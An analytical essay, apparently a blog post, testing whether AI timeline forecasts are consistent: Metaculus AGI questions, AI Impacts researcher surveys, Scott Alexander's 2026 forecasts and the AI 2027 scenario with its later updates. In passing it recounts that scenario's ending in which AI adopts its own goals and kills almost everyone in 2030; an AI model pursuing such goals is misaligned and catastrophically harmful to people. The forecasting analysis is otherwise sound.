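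Old forecasts may also contribute to the discrepancy. Someone who moves her date for general AI forward by two years can easily forget that she once entered a gap of five years. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the distance between the median dates shrank by 30 months, but the median forecast of the gap fell by less than five months. Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, which limits the problem but can't solve it if few people return to a question.

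Another reader suspected that the site had "unexploited arbitrage opportunities" because its forecasters were too few and too weakly motivated. Metaculus has no trading, so arbitrage isn't literally possible, but forecasters do have little reason to make their answers consistent, especially on a question that stays open until 2150. Something else must create the mismatch, though, since weak incentives only explain why it lasts.

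The difference between medians and gaps could explain the whole discrepancy without any forecaster having made a mistake, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because the groups of forecasters also differ.

### How the medians moved from 2025 to 2026

The next table gives the medians on each date, except that the August 2025 row combines readings from 9 August for general AI, 31 August for weak AGI and 4 July for the gap.

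| Date | Weak AGI | General AI | Months between the medians | Median gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | 63 | 29.9 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | | |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 | |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weak AGI moved ten months later, while the median date for general AI moved eight months earlier. If both mainly tracked the pace of AI progress, they should have moved in the same direction.

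One possible reason is a leftover test in the weak AGI question, the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. As months passed without an announced success, forecasters could have decided that no one was trying and moved their weak AGI dates later without changing their minds about AI. The general AI question doesn't include the game. Its 75% requirement for every academic subject also disappeared some time before the March reading, which might have made the forecast date slightly earlier, although the robot requirement is a much bigger obstacle.

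The simplest reason is that forecasters discard dates that pass without weak AGI. In late October 2025 the page for casens's question listed a 25% chance of weak AGI by 9 April 2026, 50% by 27 September 2027 and 75% by May 2031. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, 30% of it lay before 26 July 2026. If forecasters had seen no weak AGI by then, and had only discarded that 30% and scaled up the rest, their new median would have been the old 65% point, around the end of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so after allowing for the time that had passed, forecasters had become more optimistic about weak AGI.

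The general AI forecast had less probability to lose because most of it was on dates well after July 2026. Anthony's page gave its lower quartile as 13 October 2028. The same good news about AI could therefore move the general AI median earlier without being enough to stop the weak AGI median from moving later.

By 26 October 2026, both median forecasts had moved earlier, weak AGI's by almost a year and general AI's by almost two. This looks like the effect of a shared cause, such as AI progressing faster than forecasters had expected.

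In the October reading, the lower quartile for weak AGI is 23 September 2026, more than a month before the reading, so forecasters as a group gave at least a 25% chance that weak AGI had already arrived. This makes sense under the rules, because the question can later be resolved to an earlier date. Some forecasters may believe that an existing model qualifies and that only a formal ruling is missing. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

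### Must weak AGI come first?

If general AI requires weak AGI, then weak AGI must be at least as likely as general AI to have arrived by any given date. Comparing the medians checks this at only one point on each forecast's cumulative probability curve, but comparing the lower and upper quartiles checks two more.

| Chance of arrival | Weak AGI by | General AI by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 |
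| 50% | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| 75% | 1 November 2029 | October 2036 |

The October 2026 forecasts pass the consistency check because weak AGI comes before general AI in every row. The August 2025 quartiles also passed, but the far ends of those curves did not. At that time, Metaculus gave a 2.3% chance that weak AGI would arrive after 2200 or not at all, and a 1.4% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199 or not at all. General AI was therefore more likely to arrive by the end of 2199 (98.6%) than weak AGI was to arrive by a slightly later date (97.7%).

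A one-percentage-point difference between two crowds' forecasts for 2200, made three weeks apart, matters little. It might not be a mistake, because the general question's requirements don't include all of the weak question's. A system that could fool hostile judges for two hours would surely win the silver prize and understand the pronouns in Winograd schemas. But it could pass every general test and still fail the weak question, either because it had never learned an Atari game or because it had studied hundreds of SAT exams.

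The rule therefore needs room for exceptions, in which general AI arrives by a date but weak AGI does not. The forecasts of August 2025 are consistent only if these exceptions have a probability of at least about 0.9%. Most people would probably expect few exceptions, since the developers of a general AI could have it play *Montezuma's Revenge* within days. The limit on SAT exams is harder to get around, because a later demonstration can't change what the system was trained on, and the developers might have to train another model.

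Passing a long Turing test is much closer to a true requirement for general AI, because it is one of the criteria in the general AI question. Metaculus has a separate question on when an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. In late October 2025 its quartiles were 9 November 2026, 10 May 2029 and October 2033, compared with October 2028, June 2033 and June 2045 for general AI. The Turing test date is earlier at each quartile, as it should be. For weak AGI, the order depends on how strictly the judges apply the detailed criteria. A forecaster who expects them to enforce the SAT limit exactly as written could consistently think that general AI is more likely than weak AGI by 2035.

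## Surveys of AI researchers: all tasks, all jobs and single milestones

Two forecasts by AI researchers are even harder to reconcile than Metaculus's. In the newest large survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance for every job only by 2098. Jobs seem to be made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

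### Four surveys, two dates

The forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, inviting researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In the first survey, 21% of the 1,634 people invited replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another is about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 and 2023, both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

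Each respondent pairs three probabilities with three years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

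*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) gives the dates for the first three surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, and Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its dates. The gap between the dates for all tasks and all jobs has shrunk since 2022, but the date for all jobs is now about four times as far away as the date for all tasks, compared with less than three times in 2016.

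AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so even these are old. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Someone could believe without contradiction that such a system exists and that machines won't do every task until 2042.

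### Why all jobs should not come later

If machines can do every task, they can do every task in any job. By the implication rule, all jobs must therefore be at least as likely as all tasks to be automatable by any date. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that all tasks would be automatable by 2047. Adamczewski (2024) applied AI Impacts' own method to the same data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the researchers gave only a 20% chance that all jobs would be automatable by 2051.

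The forecasts are consistent only if there is at least a 30% chance that, in 2047, machines can do every task but still can't do some job. That is three-fifths of the cases in which they can do every task. The film and AGI markets needed a much smaller share of exceptions to be consistent in early 2025. It is also harder to say what an exception would be here, since a machine would have to, for instance, do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, yet be unable to do the surgeon's job.

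Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they do not know why it exists. They were still unsure in the 2024 edition.

### Testing the explanations

Different people answered the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and 774 answered the one about all jobs. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so chance differences between groups of this size are very unlikely to produce a gap of decades in four consecutive surveys. But because the groups were separate, as in the Istanbul experiment, the gap does not show that any individual researcher is inconsistent.

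The one potentially important difference in wording is that only the question about tasks asks respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Perhaps those asked about jobs allowed for a war or some other disaster. But even if a disaster would block automation completely, it would need at least a 60% chance of happening before 2047 to reduce a 50% forecast to 20%. Few people are that pessimistic, and probably few respondents read the instructions so closely.

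The researchers might also have thought about adoption when they saw the word "labor", despite the instruction not to. A hospital, for example, might keep its surgeons for decades after machines could replace them. This would remove the contradiction, since the researchers would have answered a different question from the one asked. The forecast would still be strange. The blogger thezvi asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether researchers really expected the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

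Another possibility is that people include physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. The survey has some evidence against this. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) sorted the answers into categories. Computer and mathematical jobs came first with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. If physical work were the main obstacle, we would expect more respondents to have named manual jobs such as plumbing. The list of single tasks also included physical ones such as folding laundry and wiring a house.

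The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all jobs appears before respondents name a last job. Respondents asked about jobs first gave dates for four occupations, and they expected AI to take longer to automate the work of surgeons and AI researchers than to master any of the survey's 39 tasks. The hardest of those tasks was forecast to take 27 years, already longer than the 24 years for *all* tasks. Naming a difficult job might also push the date back by making the hardest case vivid, whereas those asked about all tasks had seen a few specific tasks, most of which researchers expected AI to master within ten years.

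Respondents thought AI would need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, but more than 27 to do an AI researcher's job. The job also includes choosing a problem, training students and noticing that a project has gone wrong, which people may not think of as tasks. Respondents may therefore have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified, in which case machines could do every such task long before they could do every job.

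Reading "every" as "almost every" would have a similar effect. Suppose machines can do 95% of tasks, and a typical job consists of 20 tasks drawn at random. The chance that machines can do all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a
similarly loose definition. It asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. At 90%, machines could do every task in only 12% of these jobs.

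These readings probably explain part of the gap, but responses to another question suggest that they don't explain all of it. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that machines could already do every task, and to estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions 30 years later. The median answer was 60%. Being vastly better is a stricter test than being better, so, leaving cost aside, the typical respondent should expect all jobs to follow all tasks within 30 years. This doesn't strictly contradict the 69-year gap, because the difference between two median dates need not equal the median expected wait. But it does suggest that researchers expect a shorter wait when they imagine machines that can already do every task than when they forecast from today.

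Many respondents may not have had a settled opinion. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares the survey to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to do so. He doubts that anyone thought these were different groups. People made up an answer on the spot, and the friendlier word influenced it. A researcher who builds robot arms may never have considered when machines will do everything, so the words "tasks" and "labor" could influence the answer in a similar way. This explanation seems to me incomplete, since random guessing would not put jobs later every time, but a lack of settled opinions would make the other effects larger.

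Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions into a single forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. This stops people from quoting only the earlier date, which he found was reported far more widely. But if respondents took the two questions to be about different things, 2073 is not a forecast for either.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Another discrepancy in the surveys comes from the format of the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years in which an event's chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance that the event would happen within certain numbers of years. The table gives the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them.

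| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All jobs | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks said in 20 years, but those asked how likely this was within 20 years gave a chance of only 30%. After AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away in one question format and 34 in the other. Forecasts for single jobs also differ by format. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by then, but about 85% of those asked for a year put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

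Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% assumes that it eventually will, which may encourage doubters to name a date they don't believe in. Some respondents resisted by writing enormous numbers, which raised the *mean* answer for a 50% chance of automating all jobs to about 784,000 years.

The gap between tasks and jobs appears in both columns, so the format can't explain it. But the format does make the date for all jobs less reliable. Half of the respondents gave no forecast beyond 50 years, so a date like 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curves fitted to their answers. Adamczewski also found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave answers near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of 50% is not a view that many of them held.

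### Songs, novels and all tasks

The milestone questions are unusually good for testing consistency. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. This definition removes several exceptions that complicate the film market, such as companies losing interest. If machines can do every task, they can write a hit song, so a consistent forecast should date the hit song no later than all tasks.

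The next table gives some of the medians that Alexander lists, with his judgement in 2023 of when AI first met each milestone.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Not by 2023 |
| Song that could pass for Taylor Swift's | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| *New York Times* bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
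| History essay for a high-school class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |

The researchers expected AI to reach the creative milestones well before it could do all tasks, as consistency requires. In 2022 they expected a bestselling novel 28 years before all tasks, and both songs more than 30 years before. In 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, they expected a Top 40 song and a bestseller before 2030, at least 17 years before all tasks. The surveys did not ask about films, but someone with these views would presumably expect a good AI film well before AI could do all tasks, as traders in the film market seemed to in 2026.

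Mathematics is the exception, because the 2023 respondents expected machines to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050, three years after their date for all tasks. About 250 people answered each milestone question, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if it isn't, the two forecasts might not contradict each other, since machines could outperform human workers at every task without solving these problems if people can't solve them either.

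The two kinds of forecast have also moved in ways that are hard to attribute to one shared cause. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, but the 32 milestones in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The milestones moved less partly because one that is five years away has little room to move earlier. However, since 2016 the date for all tasks has moved earlier while 15 of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues compared have moved later.

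### How the forecasts turned out

The 2016 forecasts looked excellent in 2023. Alexander found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and that only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. In that case, the researchers had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, but it had not.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI met nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 for that milestone was 2027. Others came three months after the survey closed, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander's judges credited it with five milestones that the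 researchers had put between four and ten years away.

His explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and keep giving it. Someone who always says "six years" for a moderately difficult problem is about right if asked in 2016, but the same answer is much too long in 2022, when the problem is a few months from being solved. Between those surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. The shift would have been zero if the researchers had kept all their predicted dates, and six years if they had kept giving the same number of years.

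The forecasts also ranked the milestones poorly. The correlation between the order the researchers expected in 2022 and the order in which AI met the milestones was only about 0.1 to 0.2. Even a researcher who was right about the general pace of AI would therefore have had little idea which milestones would come first.

The largest forecasting error so far may be in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2045. If a language model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, as the hobbyist behind the July 2026 film believed, AI has probably met that milestone almost two decades early. The 2016 forecasts put both song milestones in 2026, but these are harder to judge because a song can be good enough for the Top 40 without charting there.

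### Whether the same people expect both early

Neither the survey papers nor Adamczewski's reanalysis reports whether researchers who gave early dates for all tasks also gave early dates for milestones. Others could check this because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the anonymised answers, and Adamczewski has released the 2023 answers with his code.

In 2023 each respondent to the milestone questions saw only four of the 39 tasks, so few people were asked about any given pair. If AI Impacts assigned the tasks evenly, about 20 of the 250 people asked about the Taylor Swift song were also asked about any other given milestone. Comparing each milestone with all tasks would be easier, since far more people answered the question about all tasks.

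Any test of whether researchers who give early dates for all tasks also give early dates for single milestones must first separate the two answer formats. Each respondent kept the same format throughout, and people asked for probabilities gave later dates for nearly everything. Mixing the groups would therefore create a correlation between dates for all tasks and dates for songs, even if no researcher had connected the two.

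## Forecasters who expect AGI early: Scott Alexander and the authors of AI 2027

A crowd's forecasts can contradict each other even if nobody in it holds contradictory beliefs, but forecasts that one person publishes on the same day should be consistent. Scott Alexander, who will judge the film market, published several forecasts on one day in June 2026. He also helped to write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Neither his forecasts nor the scenario includes a date for a good AI film, but they limit the dates that someone who accepts them can consistently believe.

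### Alexander's forecasts of June 2026

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. He also estimates how long three later developments would take after AGI.

| Development after AGI | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
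|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No forecast |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

His 2% chance of a studio-quality film by 2028 dates from 2023, before Sora, so it doesn't contradict a forecast made in 2026. If he still believed it, at least 23 of the 25 percentage points he gives AGI would have to be cases where AGI arrives but the film doesn't. That would be hard to defend, even if the AGI he forecasts can't replace film directors.

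A forecaster could agree with his 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and still bet against the film. Suppose she gives the film a 50% chance if AGI arrives by then, because AGI may arrive late in that period or be bad at directing, and a 10% chance otherwise. Her forecast for the film is then 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75, or 20%, which is below the market price of 32% the day before Alexander's post.

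Two of Alexander's numbers are harder to reconcile. He describes AGI in 2031 as his "modal", or most likely, scenario. But he gives AGI a 25% chance in the 18 months to the end of 2027, and only another 25% in the seven years after that. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, 2027 gets about 17% and 2031 gets less than 4%. To be the most likely year, 2031 would need more than half of the probability for the seven-year period. He probably means that 2031 is a typical scenario, since it lies between his early and late dates.

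### A 25% chance of AGI and a bet on jobs

In the comments, one reader argued that if AGI arrived by the end of 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by then. He challenged Alexander to a bet in which Alexander would win $3,000 if it was and lose $1,000 if it wasn't.

Those odds are fair for an event with a 25% chance. But AGI could exist in December 2027 without having replaced any workers. If a collapse in employment by then had only a 2% chance, Alexander would lose $920 on average by accepting (0.98 × $1,000 − 0.02 × $3,000).

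Other readers made the same distinction between what AI can do and what people use it for. Companies sign multi-year contracts, the models cost money to run, and a business needs a much more reliable system than a successful demonstration requires. A manager of programmers wrote that a week's work now took an hour of planning and two hours of supervised work by Claude. Someone at a state agency wrote that nothing had changed there in 18 months.

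The challengers also proposed a smaller bet. If AI took half of all jobs over ten years, they reasoned, it would take 5% a year, so employment should dip soon after AGI arrived. This reasoning assumes that AI would replace people at a steady rate, but it might replace few at first and many later. It also assumes that people lose their jobs when AI does their work. They might instead move to tasks AI can't do, which would become more valuable.

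The challengers were right, though, that if AI can transform every job without reducing the number of workers, employment figures can't show whether Alexander was correct. A better bet would test ability directly, for example by giving AI the work of 100 randomly chosen knowledge workers and checking whether it could do at least 90 of the jobs.

### When 25% times 25% is the right sum

One reader multiplied Alexander's 25% for AGI by 2027 by his 25% for a delay of under three years, and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030. Another did the same sum but wasn't sure that the odds "actually multiply that way". The correct formula is

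P(early AGI and short delay) = P(early AGI) × P(short delay | early AGI).

Alexander's 25% probability of a short delay covers all possible arrival dates for AGI, including 2027 and 2045. We can use it in the formula only if the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

| Chance of a short delay if AGI arrives by 2027 | Chance of both |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 15% |

If AGI comes early, the delay before offices use it could be shorter or longer. *My AI Opinions* gives self-improving AI as the main reason to expect AGI early, and an AI that improved itself quickly might also be very good at installing itself in offices, which would shorten the delay. However, regulators and employers would have less time to prepare if AGI arrived in 2027 than if it arrived in 2040, which could lengthen the delay. Alexander considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a long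 delay.

Even if the two are independent, 1 in 16 is the minimum chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. It excludes the case where AGI arrives in mid-2028 and spreads in two years, which would also meet the deadline.

This delay does not apply to the film market, which requires only that AI be able to make the film. Alexander's forecast for AI geniuses is a better guide, since he gives a music AI "smarter than Mozart" as an example. A studio film needs competent work in many crafts but not genius, so AI should usually be able to make one sooner than his median for AI geniuses, which is four years after AGI.

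### AI 2027 as a chain of forecasts

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published with three co-authors in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced it. His colleague Eli Lifland retells the story in *50* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

The AI 2027 scenario starts with programming. By early 2026, AI makes progress in AI software 50% faster. In early 2027 it can do almost all the coding at the leading company, and then it takes over the rest of the research. Each new AI is better at designing the next one, so progress keeps accelerating. By the end of the year the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Robots then build more robots, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

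The authors now forecast several milestones along this route.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

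An AI can reach the first two without being good at video. It has to write code, choose promising experiments and interpret the results, which are mostly text and numbers. A company that wanted to reach them quickly might even close its video product to free up chips, as OpenAI did with Sora.

Progress may be uneven even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those on METR's usual tests when the work is easy and cheap to check. The writer had expected only about four times as long. If ease of checking matters this much within programming, we should expect AI to be even further behind at film, which is harder to check.

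Top-expert AI is different, because directing and editing are cognitive tasks. The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, but the definition of superintelligence, which beats the best people at *every* cognitive task, allows none. The authors should therefore expect a good AI film, and most of the other milestones that people bet on, soon after top-expert AI arrives. The main exceptions would be milestones that require physical work or other people's consent, or that nobody bothers to pursue.

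### How long the film would have to wait

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. If coding were fully automated in July 2027, these lags would put superintelligence in mid-2028 or mid-2029. Someone confident of an automated coder by mid-2027 could therefore doubt that AI will make the film by early 2028, but would need a different reason to doubt that it will do so by 2031.

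The lag depends mainly on how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose an automated coder is four years of ordinary progress away from an AI that can make a studio film. If progress runs at twice the ordinary speed, the wait is two years. If it starts at that speed but the speed doubles every six months, the first six months bring one year of ordinary progress, the next six bring two, and the last year of progress takes six weeks, so the wait is about 13 and a half months. With an automated coder in January 2027, the film would be possible in January 2029 in the first case and in February 2028 in the second, which might just meet the market's deadline.

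Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an automated coder earlier than Lifland did, but top-expert AI later. Small changes in assumptions about acceleration can also move the forecast date of the automated coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model because changing one parameter, which sets whether AI's progress on longer tasks speeds up, can move that date from 2028 to 2049.

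Alexander's numbers also depend on this lag. When AI 2027 came out, he said there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the scenario, and in 2026 he wrote that he hadn't changed his mind. If that 20% includes superintelligence by the end of 2027, it must be part of the 25% chance he gives to AGI by then. At least four-fifths of the cases of early AGI would have to lead to superintelligence within months, but he gives AI only a 25% chance of surpassing human geniuses within a year of AGI. His numbers are consistent only if early AGI is a strong sign of rapid self-improvement, or if the 20% was only about the date of AGI.

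### Grading the predictions for 2025

Because the scenario has dates, its predictions can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would be able to order food or book trips but would attract few regular users.

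The 65% figure averages very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse measure. They later added that data up to July suggested a pace of about 75%, and in August they estimated the pace at 70–90%.

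To turn a pace into a date, we divide the time between the scenario's publication and the predicted event by the pace, expressed as a fraction of the scenario's. AI 2027 predicts that coding will be automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, automating coding would take 28 months, until mid-2027.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
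|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

A slower pace also lengthens the lag between the automated coder and superintelligence, from 12 months to 16 at 75% of the original pace and to more than 18 at 65%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow too. Allowing for this moved their estimates for the 65% pace to mid-2028 for the automated coder and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

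### What a missed milestone should change

A milestone may come late because of a single delay or because progress is slower overall. Suppose a forecaster expected one milestone after six months and another after 24, and the first arrives two months late. If a single obstacle delayed it, she should expect the second after 26 months. If progress is running at 75% of the speed she assumed, she should expect it after 32. She can't tell which is right from one result, so it helps that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded many.

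A missed milestone should also count for more if it is closely connected to the final event. Suppose the forecaster gives an automated coder by the end of 2027 a 50% chance. She had expected a certain advance in coding by now, with an 80% chance if the automated coder is going to arrive in time and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the advance doesn't happen, the chance of the automated coder falls to

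(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.70) = 22%.

Now suppose she had also forecast whether China would merge its AI companies, giving it a 50% chance in the first case and 40% in the second. If China doesn't merge them, the chance of the automated coder falls only from 50% to 45%.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that this seemed not to have happened. This miss hardly affects when a company in California automates its coding. Slow progress in how much AI helps researchers should have worried them more, because the scenario's whole sequence of events depends on it.

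A poor AI film in early 2028 would be closer to the Chinese example. It would be evidence that top-expert AI hadn't arrived in time to make a better one, but only weak evidence that an automated coder hadn't arrived, because a coder doesn't need to make films.

### How the authors' dates moved in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They moved their dates earlier even though events were running behind the AI 2027 scenario. The two are consistent because, before the update, both had come to expect an automated coder much later than the scenario did.

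One reason was that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

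In August the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Forecasts based on revenue and on task length gave similar dates, and the authors' medians moved only slightly earlier. They also clarified that their forecasts assumed AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

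The largest change came in November, after METR studied progress inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

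In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. All of the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much, though Lifland's median had been around 2030. On the same condition, they give top-expert AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

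These forecasts are harder to reconcile with doubts about the film. The next table compares them with the film market's June price of 32%, the last price before the update.

| Chance of top-expert AI before 2028 | Minimum chance that it arrives without the film | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3 points | 9% |
| 50% | 18 points | 36% |
| 65% | 33 points | 51% |

Top-expert AI arriving late in 2027 could explain many of these cases. The authors expect the superhuman researcher to come first, some time in 2027, so top-expert AI would probably arrive in the last months of the year if it arrived before 2028. The market price also includes the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which the authors exclude. If a slowdown has a 30% chance and would rule out top-expert AI before 2028, a forecast of 50% falls to 35%. Someone whose forecast is 65% should probably consider the film underpriced at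 32%, unless they think there is a large chance of a slowdown.

The November update may also be too large, since it relies heavily on one report. METR's estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, and the 80% is explicitly a guess. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks many should have changed their minds months earlier, when the AI companies were already describing this acceleration.

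### More detail, less probability

Sceptics object that adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more likely when it actually makes it less likely, which is the conjunction fallacy. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Lifland accepts that detail makes a scenario less likely, and he gave the particular goals that AI adopts in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The authors had Alexander rewrite several drafts to make the story more engaging, which could make it more convincing without making any of it more likely.

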